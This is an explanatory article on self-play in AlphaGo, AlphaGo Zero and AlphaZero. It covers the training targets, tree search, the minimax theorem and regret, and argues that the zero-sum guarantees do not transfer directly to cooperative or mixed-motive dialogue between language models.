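# Self-play in AlphaGo and why it does not transfer directly to non-zero-sum dialogue

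## Games, rewards and learning by playing oneself

Self-play trains a program on games in which copies of it play every side. The best-known program trained this way is AlphaGo, which the AI company DeepMind built to play the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest human players, four games to one. Experts at the time thought that level of play was at least ten years away, according to Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that the program first learned plausible moves from games between human experts and then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and started from random moves. Silver and Hassabis (2017) reported in *AlphaGo Zero* that after three days of self-play it won 100 games to 0 against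 the version that had beaten Lee.

Language models look like good candidates for self-play because one model can write both sides of thousands of conversations without a human partner. Whether a model could become a superhuman negotiator or tutor this way is less clear. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) call it an open question whether the principles behind AlphaGo carry over to language models. They point out that most language tasks are at least partly cooperative, while the theoretical guarantee behind self-play holds only for certain competitive games.

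### Policies, rewards and equilibria

A policy is a rule, now usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a Go program, the situation is the board and the actions are the legal moves. For a language model in dialogue, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is the next message. A reward is a number that measures how well things went, and reinforcement learning adjusts a policy so that it collects more reward. The reward often comes late. A game of Go may last a couple of hundred moves but produce only one result, from which the algorithm must work out which moves contributed to it. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes this as the problem that had long held the field back.

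The reward also defines the task. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, an early example of self-play, scored a position partly by which side had more pieces. In the *IBM Journal* in 1959, Samuel noted that reversing the sign of that term would make the program play "give-away" checkers, where the aim is to lose one's pieces, and that it would get better at this with practice.

When there is a second player, whether a policy is good depends on what that player does. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. Self-play means training a policy on interactions in which current or earlier copies of it take the other roles. This is attractive because the opponents improve along with the learner. But each player's surroundings include the other players, so the problem each one faces changes as the others learn. *A Review of Cooperation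 in Multi-agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) discusses this drawback under the name of non-stationarity.

### Three kinds of game

Games differ in how the players' rewards relate to one another. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is Anna's reward and the second is Ben's.

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Suppose Anna and Ben each lay down a coin. Anna wins if the faces match, and Ben wins if they differ.

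| | Ben: heads | Ben: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Anna: heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Anna: tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

No cell in the table is an equilibrium, because the losing player would have done better by choosing the other face. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses at random between the two faces with equal probability.

In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward. Suppose a phone call between Anna and Ben drops. If both ring back, they get the engaged tone, and if both wait, nothing happens.

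| | Ben: ring | Ben: wait |
|---|---|---|
| Anna: ring | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Anna: wait | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Both cells in which exactly one of them rings are equilibria, and they are equally good.

In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Suppose there are three cakes, and Anna and Ben each write down a claim to one or two of them. If the claims add up to more than three, neither gets anything.

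| | Ben: claims one | Ben: claims two |
|---|---|---|
| Anna: claims one | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Anna: claims two | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

There are again two equilibria, the cells where one player claims two cakes and the other claims one. Both players want to avoid the clash in the bottom right corner, but they disagree about who should claim only one.

Talking for a minute beforehand would be worthless in the coin game, because Ben has no reason to believe anything Anna tells him about her choice. Liao and colleagues cite the general result that fully rational players have no use for communication in a two-player zero-sum game. With the dropped call, one sentence ("I'll ring you") solves the whole problem. With the cakes, talk can prevent the clash, but each player also has a motive to announce first, and firmly, that they are taking two. AlphaGo succeeded at a game of the first kind, whereas conversation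 is useful in the second and third.

Pure conflict is also rare among possible games. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) considers all the games in which two players have two options each and rank the possible outcomes. The overwhelming majority of these 144 games contain some common interest. Adding a third player usually gives at least two of the three something to cooperate on. A count of possible games is weak evidence of how often each one comes up in life, but the paper also judges, plausibly, that pure conflict is rare in the real world. Machine learning researchers have nonetheless given it disproportionate attention. In a rough keyword analysis, 10–15% of the citations of multi-agent work in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on pure conflict, against 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent papers. One likely reason is that competitive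 games provide an easy test (did the program beat its opponent?) and a natural series of stronger opponents, as *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) observes.

### A conversation as a game

A dialogue becomes a game once someone specifies who speaks when, what each speaker knows, when the conversation ends and what reward each speaker receives. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026), a paper on training language models for social games, defines such a game for two players who take turns. On each turn, the speaker has access to the conversation so far and some private information, and draws a message from its policy. This message is the speaker's action and is added to the conversation history. After the last turn, each player receives a reward that depends on the whole exchange.

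Dialogue already differs from Go in two ways. Speakers do not see each other's private information, whereas Go players see the entire board. There is also no useful limit on what a speaker might say next, while a Go player has at most 361 points to choose from. The paper's one further condition, *R*₀ + *R*₁ = 0, makes the speakers rivals, with a win worth +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. If the condition were *R*₀ = *R*₁ instead, the same description would fit two people solving a problem together.

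Deal or No Deal, a negotiation game that Mike Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2017, is an example. Two players face a shared pool of five to seven items: books, hats and balls. Each has a private list of what every item is worth to them, and neither can score more than 10 points. They exchange messages until one of them submits a private proposal stating which items that player will take. The other must then submit their own proposal, which ends the game. If the two proposals together account for exactly the items in the pool, each player scores the value of their share. Otherwise, both score zero.

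Liao and colleagues noticed that a small change to the reward can turn this game into any of the three kinds. Let *X* be the value to Anna of the items she gets, and *Y* the value to Ben of the items he gets. Anna's reward is then *X* + λ*Y* and Ben's is *Y* + λ*X*, where λ is a number between −1 and 1. Suppose the pool holds two books, a hat and three balls. Anna values each book at 3 and every other item at 1. Ben values the hat at 5 and every other item at 1. They agree that Anna takes both books and two balls, so *X* is 8, and Ben takes the hat and one ball, so *Y* is 6.

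| λ | Kind of game | Anna's reward | Ben's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mixed-motive | 8 | 6 |
| 1 | Common-payoff | 14 | 14 |
| −1 | Zero-sum | 2 | −2 |

The items, messages and deal are the same in every row. Yet in the last row Ben should have refused to sign, because a failed negotiation would have left him with 0 instead of −2.

Everyday kinds of talk can be placed roughly on the same scale. Tutoring is close to the common-payoff end, since tutor and pupil both do well if the pupil understands the material. It is further from that end if the pupil only wants to finish tonight's homework. Joint planning is a little further along than tutoring. Two friends arranging a holiday both want the trip to succeed, but one may prefer museums and the other the beach. Negotiation covers the broad middle, and a debate in front of an audience that votes for one side is at the zero-sum end. The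 reward determines the position, however, and the name of the activity is only a rough guide. For example, two debaters who split the ticket sales have a common interest in putting on a good evening. Du and colleagues reserve "opponent" for zero-sum games and use "co-player" everywhere else.

### Whose interests count, and how anyone knows the result

Go differs from a tutoring session in two separate ways. First, Go players have opposed interests, while a tutor and pupil largely share theirs. Second, a computer can determine the winner of a Go game by applying the rules to the final position, but whether a lesson went well is a matter of judgment. A training program for tutoring therefore needs a person or a model to assess the conversation, and it uses that assessment as the reward.

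Whether a game is zero-sum is separate from whether its outcome can be scored exactly. In the cooperative version of Deal or No Deal, the players' interests are fully shared, and simple arithmetic gives an exact score. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) describes a zero-sum contest in which a "Challenger" writes instructions, a "Solver" answers them, and the Solver's gain is the Challenger's loss. But no fixed rules determine how good an answer to an open-ended instruction is, so the result of the contest is only as reliable as the scores given to the answers.

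Self-play can also work in language when the game is zero-sum. In *SPIRAL* (2025), as in AlphaGo, a single model plays both sides of a turn-based zero-sum game, and the only reward is a win, a draw or a loss at the end. The difference is that *SPIRAL* uses a language model and games conducted in text. Hassabis gives a related case in AlphaProof, which combines language models with the learning and search methods of AlphaGo's successors to prove formal mathematical statements. Proving a statement involves no opponent, but a computer can check a formal proof line by line.

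The two differences cause problems that need different repairs. A more reliable judge will not help a program that has learned to cooperate only with its own copies, and a judge that gives high scores too easily will still do so if the speakers are made rivals. AlphaGo had both opposed interests and an exact score, so we cannot tell from its success alone how much each contributed. Experiments on Deal or No Deal help isolate the effect of interests, since λ changes them while the scoring stays exact, but they do not address the measurement problem. Liao and colleagues expect that real-world uses of self-play will have to rely on learned evaluators instead of a game score.

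### From checkers to Go

AlphaGo's predecessors had the same two advantages. Samuel chose checkers partly because it has a definite goal and known, definite rules, which he remarked that many problems of economic importance lack. His program played as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its method of scoring positions after every move, while Beta kept the same method for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta adopted its method. If Alpha lost too often, usually three times, the program changed Alpha's scoring drastically to get it out of a dead end. After 8 or 10 hours of machine time, a program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it. TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro built for backgammon in the early 1990s, replaced Samuel's scoring formula with a neural network that chose the moves for both sides, starting from random play. With no backgammon knowledge beyond the position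 of the pieces, it played as well after 200,000 games as a program that had learned from expert games. A later version, with some hand-designed features added, lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. Tesauro thought the dice had helped by repeatedly forcing the program into unfamiliar positions. He warned that without them, a program training against itself might see only a narrow range of positions and settle on "some horrible strategy" that works only against itself, as researchers had already found in checkers and Go. Progress took longest in Go. Monte Carlo tree search, a search method based on random sampling, greatly improved Go programs from 2006, but according to Plaat they then stalled at around the level of a strong amateur until AlphaGo combined that search with deep neural networks.

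## How AlphaGo turned game results into training targets

A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can try every continuation. To reduce the search, a program can consider only the more plausible moves, which it chooses with a policy. It can also stop before the end of the game and estimate who is ahead with a value function, which gives the expected result from each position. AlphaGo used neural networks for both. But a network learns from examples of right answers, and a game of Go provides only one, the result. DeepMind's researchers found two ways to get many training targets from that result, the first in 2016 and a simpler one a year later.

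### The 2016 system

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a 13-layer policy network to predict human moves, using about 30 million positions from games between strong players on KGS, an online Go server. The network predicted the human's move in 57.0% of positions outside the training set, compared with 44.4% for the best result from any other group. Imitation provides a target for every move of every game, so learning is fast, but the target is only the move a person chose, whether or not it helped that person to win.

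The second stage brought in the result. The researchers copied the imitation network and had the copy play against earlier versions of itself. They labelled every position in a finished game with a number *z*, which was +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. For each move *a* that the learner had played in a position *s*, they then adjusted its weights ρ by the policy-gradient rule:

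Δρ ∝ *z* · ∂ log *p*(*a* | *s*) / ∂ρ

After a win, this rule makes every move the learner played more likely, and after a loss it makes them all less likely. A blunder in a won game therefore becomes more likely, as does the move that decided the game. These errors cancel only over many games, because good moves appear in won games more often than bad ones do. This stage took one day on 50 graphics processors and used 1.28 million games, in 10,000 batches of 128.

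The researchers drew each game's opponent at random from a pool of past versions of the network, so that the learner would not specialise in beating its latest self. They added the current version to the pool every 500 batches. The trained network won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network. It also won 85% of its games without lookahead against Pachi, an open-source program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. The best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11% against Pachi.

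In the third stage, a separate value network learned to predict what *z* would be if the improved policy played both sides from a given position. The researchers first trained it on complete human games, but it memorised them, with a mean squared error of 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game are not independent examples, because they differ by a single stone and all carry the same label. A network that recognises the game can therefore predict the winner without learning anything about the position.

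To fix this, the researchers used only one position per game. This took far more games than the 160,000 in the human data, so they generated new ones through self-play. For each new game, they drew a random number *U* between 1 and 450. The imitation network played the first *U* − 1 moves, the program made one legal move at random, and the improved policy then played both sides to the end. The researchers added only the position just after the random move to the training set, along with the game's result. With 30 million positions from 30 million games, the error was 0.226 on the training set and 0.234 on new positions, so little memorising remained.

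AlphaGo used search only after this training. During a match, it ran a tree search in which the policy network suggested moves. Its assessment of each resulting position was half the value network's estimate and half the result of a "rollout", in which a much cruder policy quickly played the game out to the end. Silver and colleagues rated different versions on the Elo scale, where a lead of 230 points means winning about 79% of games. The policy network alone was rated 1,517, and the full program on a single machine was rated 2,890.

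The search worked better with move suggestions from the imitation network than from the network improved by self-play, even though the imitation network lost four in five games to it. Silver and colleagues presume that this is because humans pick a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. The value network's estimates, however, worked better when they were based on the self-play policy than on the imitation policy. So in the program that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, self-play helped mainly by improving the estimates of who was winning.

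### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

For the version that played Lee Sedol, the researchers trained the value network on games AlphaGo had played using search, and they repeated this several times. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) describes how AlphaGo Zero extended this into a loop in which the search produces training data for the network and the network then guides the next search.

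AlphaGo Zero has one network instead of two. Its input, *s*, is the arrangement of stones in the current position and the seven before it, plus the colour to play. Its output is a pair, (*p*, *v*) = *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*), where θ is the network's weights. The first part, *p*, is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The second, *v*, runs from −1 (the player to move is certain to lose) to +1 (certain to win). The first estimates are random because the weights are random at the start.

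Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search of 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. (The name comes from older programs that played random games to the end. AlphaGo Zero has no rollouts.) The search builds a tree of positions. For each move *a* from a position *s*, it stores the network's probability *P*(*s*, *a*), the number of simulations that have tried the move, *N*(*s*, *a*), and the average value of the positions they reached, *Q*(*s*, *a*). Every simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the largest *Q* + *U*, where

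*U*(*s*, *a*) = *k* · *P*(*s*, *a*) · √(Σ<sub>*b*</sub> *N*(*s*, *b*)) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

The sum under the root is the number of visits to all moves from *s*, and *k* is a constant. *Q* is higher for moves that have turned out well so far. *U* is a bonus for moves with a high probability and few visits, and it shrinks each time the search tries the move. When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once. The search then passes the resulting *v* back along the path, adding a visit to each move and updating its *Q* to the new average. The sign of *v* changes at every step back, because a position that is good for Black is exactly as bad for White.

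At the end of the search, the program turns the visit counts into move probabilities π:

π(*a*) = *N*(*a*)<sup>1/τ</sup> / Σ<sub>*b*</sub> *N*(*b*)<sup>1/τ</sup>

For the first 30 moves of a training game, the "temperature" τ is 1, so the program plays each move with a probability proportional to how often the search visited it. After that, τ is close to zero and the program plays the most visited move. It also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities at the root of the tree, one part noise to three parts network, so that the search can try any move. The noise and the temperature vary the positions, much as dice do in backgammon.

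The program plays both colours in this way until both sides pass, one side's prospects are so poor that it resigns, or the game reaches 722 moves. It then scores the final board by the rules and stores each position of the game as a triple (*s*, π, *z*), with *z* defined as before. Training draws positions at random from the most recent 500,000 games and adjusts θ to reduce the loss

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − πᵀ log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

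The first term measures how far the predicted result was from the actual one. The second is the cross-entropy, which is the negative sum of each search probability times the logarithm of the network's probability for the same move. It is smallest when *p* equals π. The third is a small penalty on large weights (*c* is 0.0001), which discourages memorising.

### One position, worked through

Suppose Black is to move and has only three legal moves. The network gives *p* = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and *v* = 0.2. The 1,600 simulations visit the moves 400, 1,000 and 200 times. With τ = 1, dividing these counts by 1,600 gives π = (0.25, 0.625, 0.125). The table below adds average values *Q* that would lead to these counts if *k* is 5, the setting in the 2016 program.

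| Move | *p* | Visits | π | *Q* | *U* | *Q* + *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 400 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.3 | 1,000 | 0.625 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.2 | 200 | 0.125 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

Early on, the search roughly follows the network. If the first 100 visits split 50, 30 and 20, the three bonuses are almost equal (0.49, 0.48 and 0.48), so differences in *Q* determine which move is visited next. B has the best average, so it gets more visits. Each visit lowers B's bonus, until the sum of *Q* and the bonus is equal for all three moves. Move C ends up with a higher average than A but only half as many visits, because the network gave A two and a half times C's probability. The final visit counts therefore reflect both the network's probabilities and the averages from the search.

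Black goes on to win, so *z* = 1. The value error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The cross-entropy is

−(0.25 ln 0.5 + 0.625 ln 0.3 + 0.125 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.173 + 0.752 + 0.201 ≈ 1.13

Even a network that matched π perfectly would have a cross-entropy of 0.90 here, because π is spread over three moves. Only the remaining 0.23 or so is avoidable. A training step on this position raises *v*, makes B more likely, and makes A and C less likely.

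In the next position of the same game, White is to move. White lost, so *z* = −1 for that position. If the network's estimate for White was −0.3, the value error is (−1 + 0.3)² = 0.49, and training pushes the estimate further down. A single result can label every position for both players, with only a change of sign. One player's score would not be enough in the game of dividing three cakes, where Ben could get 1 or 2 when Anna gets 1. A program for that game would need a separate value estimate for each player.

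### Why the search and the result make good targets

One training target comes from the search and shows which moves the network should have preferred. The other is the game's result, which shows how well the player does when it follows the search.

In the worked position, the *Q* column gives an expected average value of 0.177 for a player choosing moves with the network's probabilities *p*, and 0.235 for one choosing with π. Choosing with π is better because the search used more information. The network assessed the position on the board once, while the search drew on assessments of many later positions, which the rules of Go let it construct exactly. Positions near the end are usually easier to assess, and once a simulated game is over, the rules determine the result. Averaging also helps. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver,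 Hubert and colleagues, 2017) points out that a neural network makes occasional large errors, which tend to cancel in an average over a large subtree. Traditional chess programs instead search by taking the best move for each side at every step, which can carry the largest error to the top of the tree.

One might wonder why the target is the visit counts and not simply the move with the highest *Q*. The designers of AlphaGo arrived at the formula for *U* by hand, but Jean-Bastien Grill, a DeepMind researcher, and colleagues later found a justification for it. In *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020), they proved that the visit counts approximate the policy *y* that maximises

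Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *Q*(*a*) *y*(*a*) − λ · KL(*p*, *y*)

The first part is the expected value of playing according to *y*. The second part penalizes moving away from the network's policy, using KL, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The weight λ shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of simulations, so the solution stays near *p* after a short search and depends mostly on *Q* after a long one. The solution is *y*(*a*) = λ*p*(*a*) / (α − *Q*(*a*)), where α is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. In the worked position, λ is about 0.125 and α is 0.36, and the formula gives 0.25, 0.625 and 0.125. This α is also the common total in the last column of the table. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) likewise describes the ideal policy as the one that makes *Q* + *U*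 equal for all moves.

The result *z* is a much cruder signal. It doesn't distinguish good moves from bad ones, and in any one game it can be misleading. But the prediction that minimises squared error is the average result. If the player to move wins 60% of games from positions like the one above, the average of *z* is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. In that case the network's estimate was exactly right, and the error of 0.64 arose because the outcome of a single game is uncertain. Over many games, the corrections from wins and losses balance out, and *v* settles at the true average.

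That average describes games in which the search chose the moves, so *v* comes to estimate how well the network plays with search rather than on its own. The next search uses these better values to find better moves, and the results of those moves train *v* again. Alternating between evaluating a policy and improving it is an old method called policy iteration, and Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero as an approximate form of it.

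The alternation can also stall. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) notes that the search improves the policy only as long as the value estimates are accurate enough. If *Q* is wrong about move B, π is wrong too, and the network learns the mistake. The paper also points out that a game of 200 moves yields 200 search results but only one game result, so the values can lag behind the policy. This imbalance led the 2016 team to use one position per game. AlphaGo Zero went back to using every position. Silver and colleagues think that making one network learn both tasks regularised it. The network also had a constant supply of new games.

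### What the training produced

The first full run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, which had trained for several months. In the 100–0 match, both programs had the same two-hour time limits used against Lee. AlphaGo Zero ran on four of Google's TPU chips and its opponent on 48.

In games from three hours into training, the program played mostly to capture stones, as human beginners do. By 19 hours, it had learned which groups of stones can survive and how to build influence and territory. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later played previously unknown variations more often. But it was late to learn "ladders", long chains of forced captures that are among the first things human players learn.

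A second run with a larger network lasted about 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals, used the same algorithm but had started from human games and some hand-designed features. AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating was 5,185, compared with 4,858 for Master and 3,739 for the version that beat Lee. The researchers also tested the 40-day network without search, always playing the move with the highest probability, and its rating was 3,055. With a gap of over 2,000 points, it would almost never beat the same network with search. The network had not learned everything the search could find, so the search could still supply better targets.

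The 100–0 result does not measure the effect of self-play alone, because the new program also had a better network design. When Silver and colleagues trained different designs on the same games, switching to a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. A fairer comparison is with a network of the same design that they trained on human games from KGS. It predicted professionals' moves better than the three-day self-play network did (54.3% correct against 49.0%), but it played worse, and AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. Silver and colleagues also write that the human-trained network better predicted who won professional games, but the errors they report are higher for that network (0.207) than for the self-play one (0.177).

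This comparison is stronger evidence for self-play than the match was, because the two players shared a network design but learned from different data. It also shows that two plausible measures of skill can rank players differently, since the network that agreed more with experts was the weaker player.

### What AlphaZero changed

AlphaZero, the next version, applied almost the same loop to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, lists the differences. AlphaGo Zero estimated the probability of winning, but chess games are often drawn, so AlphaZero estimated the expected outcome, counting a draw as 0. AlphaGo Zero also learned from eight versions of each position, because a Go board can be rotated and reflected. AlphaZero didn't use these extra versions, because turning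 the board changes what a chess position means. It also used nearly the same settings for all three games, while AlphaGo Zero's had been tuned to Go.

In AlphaGo Zero, a new version of the network had to win more than 55% of 400 test games against the best version so far before it could produce training games. AlphaZero dropped this test and used the latest network to play both sides of each training game.

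None of this visibly weakened play. AlphaZero won 61% of its games against the three-day AlphaGo Zero. In a match of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, and it beat the shogi champion Elmo in 91.2% of games. Training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go, with 5,000 TPUs generating games. Independent training runs all reached a similar level, so the results did not depend on a lucky start.

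### What the loop depends on

The loop needs exact rules. Silver and colleagues list perfect knowledge of the rules first among the things they gave AlphaGo Zero, which uses them to find the legal moves, construct the position that follows each move, and score any simulated game that reaches its end. A later system, MuZero, plans without known rules by learning a model of how situations change and running the tree search inside that model, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). But it still has to learn the model from real play, where the rules determine what each move does and what it earns.

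The method also needs a scorer that is exact and takes very little compute, since the first run alone required 4.9 million results. Under the scoring rules that people use, the result is not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled the boundaries of their territories. For training, the researchers therefore used Tromp–Taylor scoring, a version of the rules that a computer can apply to any final board. Resignation saves time but replaces the true result with the program's own estimate. The researchers therefore switched it off in 10% of games and had the program play to the end, to make sure that fewer than 5% of the games it would have resigned were winnable.

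A third requirement is a search that improves on the policy, which depends on how many simulations the program can run relative to the number of moves. AlphaGo Zero had enough, with 1,600 simulations for at most 362 moves. Grill and colleagues found that performance drops sharply when there are few simulations. The search cannot raise the probability of a move it never tries, and a few dozen visits give only coarse probabilities. Danihelka and colleagues (2022) showed in *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* that AlphaZero can fail to improve its policy if the search does not visit every move at the root. Their alternative draws a limited set of candidate moves at random, guided by the network, and divides the simulations among them. As *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) explains, the method then discards the weaker candidates in rounds until one is left, and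 it trains the network on estimated values instead of visit counts. This guarantees an improvement even with few simulations, but only if the value estimates are right. A conversation has far more possible next moves than Go, and the listener's reply does not follow from any rule.

Finally, the loop needs an opponent that improves with the learner. If AlphaGo Zero had kept playing the random mover it started as, it would soon have won every game. Then *z* would have been +1 for all of its own positions, good and bad, and would have provided no information for improving the value estimates. Against a copy of equal strength, the result remains uncertain however strong the learner becomes. Playing only related programs does distort measurements of strength, so Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol when they calculated Elo ratings. Otherwise, AlphaGo's ratings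 would have been unrealistically high. They describe their method as "most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information", and a win against a copy is meaningful because the game is zero-sum.

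## Why beating a copy is enough in a two-player zero-sum game

A program that trains only against copies of itself will later face opponents that play differently. In a two-player zero-sum game, there is a theoretical reason to expect that this training also prepares the program for those opponents. The reason rests on the minimax theorem, which the mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928.

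### The minimax theorem

A strategy here means a complete plan for the game, which may leave some choices to chance. Let *u*₁(*p*, *q*) be player one's average reward when player one uses strategy *p* and player two uses strategy *q*, and let *u*₂(*p*, *q*) be player two's. In a zero-sum game, *u*₁ = −*u*₂. If each player has a finite number of possible plans, then

max<sub>*p*</sub> min<sub>*q*</sub> *u*₁(*p*, *q*) = min<sub>*q*</sub> max<sub>*p*</sub> *u*₁(*p*, *q*) = *v*

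On the left side of the equation, player one commits to a strategy first, and player two responds with whatever is worst for player one. On the right, player two commits first. According to the theorem, responding second is no advantage once players can randomise. In the coin game, Anna wins if the two faces match. If Anna had to announce a face, Ben would choose the other one and she would get −1. If Ben had to announce a face, Anna would copy it and get 1. But a player who announces "I'll toss my coin" doesn't reveal which face will come up, so both sides of the equation are 0.

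Game theorists call *v* the value of the game. A minimax strategy for player one guarantees an average of at least *v* against any opponent. In Go, this guarantee could be useless for one colour. If White wins with perfect play, for example, Black is guaranteed only −1. But if the players take each colour equally often, the values for the two colours cancel out, so a minimax player would win at least half of its games on average against any opponent.

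### Why an equilibrium strategy is safe against strangers

Suppose self-play has reached an equilibrium (*p*, *q*), and a stranger with a different strategy *q*′ takes player two's place. At an equilibrium, player two cannot gain by switching, so

*u*₂(*p*, *q*′) ≤ *u*₂(*p*, *q*)

Because *u*₂ = −*u*₁, reversing the signs gives

*u*₁(*p*, *q*′) ≥ *u*₁(*p*, *q*)

Whatever the stranger fails to earn goes to player one, so player one does at least as well against the stranger as against the training partner. No other strategy offers player one a better guarantee, because every alternative *p*′ earns *u*₁(*p*, *q*) or less against *q*. Therefore *u*₁(*p*, *q*) is the value *v*, and *p* is a minimax strategy.

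A policy that plays both sides breaks even with itself on average, so its score against a copy is a poor measure of its strength. A better test is whether any other strategy can beat the copy. If none can, the policy and its copy are at an equilibrium, and no opponent can beat the policy on average. Self-play tries to reach that point by repeatedly finding a strategy that beats the current copy.

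Players from different training runs can also be combined. Suppose a second run ends at another equilibrium, (*p*\*, *q*\*), and player one from the first run meets player two from the second. Then

*u*₁(*p*, *q*) ≤ *u*₁(*p*, *q*\*) ≤ *u*₁(*p*\*, *q*\*)

The first inequality is the result just proved, with *q*\* as the stranger. The second holds because player one cannot gain by switching from *p*\* to *p* against *q*\*. Starting from the second run instead gives *u*₁(*p*\*, *q*\*) ≤ *u*₁(*p*\*, *q*) ≤ *u*₁(*p*, *q*), so all four rewards equal *v*. The pair (*p*, *q*\*) is also an equilibrium, because *p* stops player two from doing better and *q*\* stops player one from doing better. Neither player has to be adjusted for the run that produced the other, even if the two runs led to very different styles of play.

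This fails in the dropped phone call example. If Anna learned to call back in one training run and Ben learned to call back in another, both will call and get the engaged tone.

### Low regret and average play

The proof assumes that training reaches an equilibrium. One way to show that it gets close is to measure regret. A player's regret after *T* rounds is the most the player could have earned with one fixed strategy against the opponent's actual play, minus what the player did earn. Regret is low if the regret per round shrinks towards zero as *T* grows.

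Let *w* be player one's average reward per round, and let *R*₁ and *R*₂ be the two players' regrets. Let *p̄* and *q̄* be the averages of the strategies they used. A fixed strategy *p*′ would have earned the same average against player two's successive strategies as against *q̄*. From the definition of regret, for every *p*′,

*u*₁(*p*′, *q̄*) ≤ *w* + *R*₁/*T*

Player two's average reward is −*w*, so the same reasoning gives, for every *q*′,

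*u*₁(*p̄*, *q*′) ≥ *w* − *R*₂/*T*

Setting *q*′ = *q̄* in the second line shows that *p̄* earns at least *w* − *R*₂/*T* against *q̄*. The first line shows that no other strategy earns more than *w* + *R*₁/*T* against *q̄*. Player one can therefore gain at most (*R*₁ + *R*₂)/*T* by switching from *p̄*, and the same limit applies to player two. *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games* (2024) credits this result to Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire, who published it in 1999.

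The argument works because a single number, *w*, describes both players' rewards. How fast the average approaches equilibrium depends on the learning method. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019) proves that regret over *T* rounds grows in proportion to √*T* for gradient descent in games with two actions per player and a single equilibrium in which both players randomise. The possible gain from switching then shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T*, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds.

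### A cycle in rock-paper-scissors

The result applies to the average of all the strategies used in training, and the latest strategy can be much worse. Suppose a program plays rock-paper-scissors against a copy of itself, with a win worth 1 and a loss −1. After every game, each copy switches to the move that beats the one it just played. The table shows how much the latest strategy and the average strategy would each lose per game, on average, against the best possible opponent.

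| Round | Latest policy | Worst loss, latest | Average policy (rock, paper, scissors) | Worst loss, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Paper | 1 | ½, ½, 0 | ½ |
| 3 | Scissors | 1 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0 |
| 4 | Rock | 1 | ½, ¼, ¼ | ¼ |
| 100 | Rock | 1 | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.01 |

Both copies have low regret because they always draw, and no fixed move would have had more than one extra win over its losses. The average policy therefore approaches the equilibrium, in which each move has a probability of one third. The latest policy never improves, although every version beats the one before it in every game. Each new version would have passed AlphaGo Zero's test, which required it to beat the best version so far.

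Learning more gradually does not necessarily solve the problem. The multiplicative weights algorithm raises the probability of actions that have done well and has low regret against any opponent. According to *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No Regret Learning* (2020), James Bailey and Georgios Piliouras found in 2018 that when both players use it in a zero-sum game, their latest strategies drift away from any equilibrium in which both players give every action some probability. Researchers therefore distinguish between convergence of the average strategies, the best pair found so far and the latest pair, as in *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (2026).

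### What the theorem leaves open in Go

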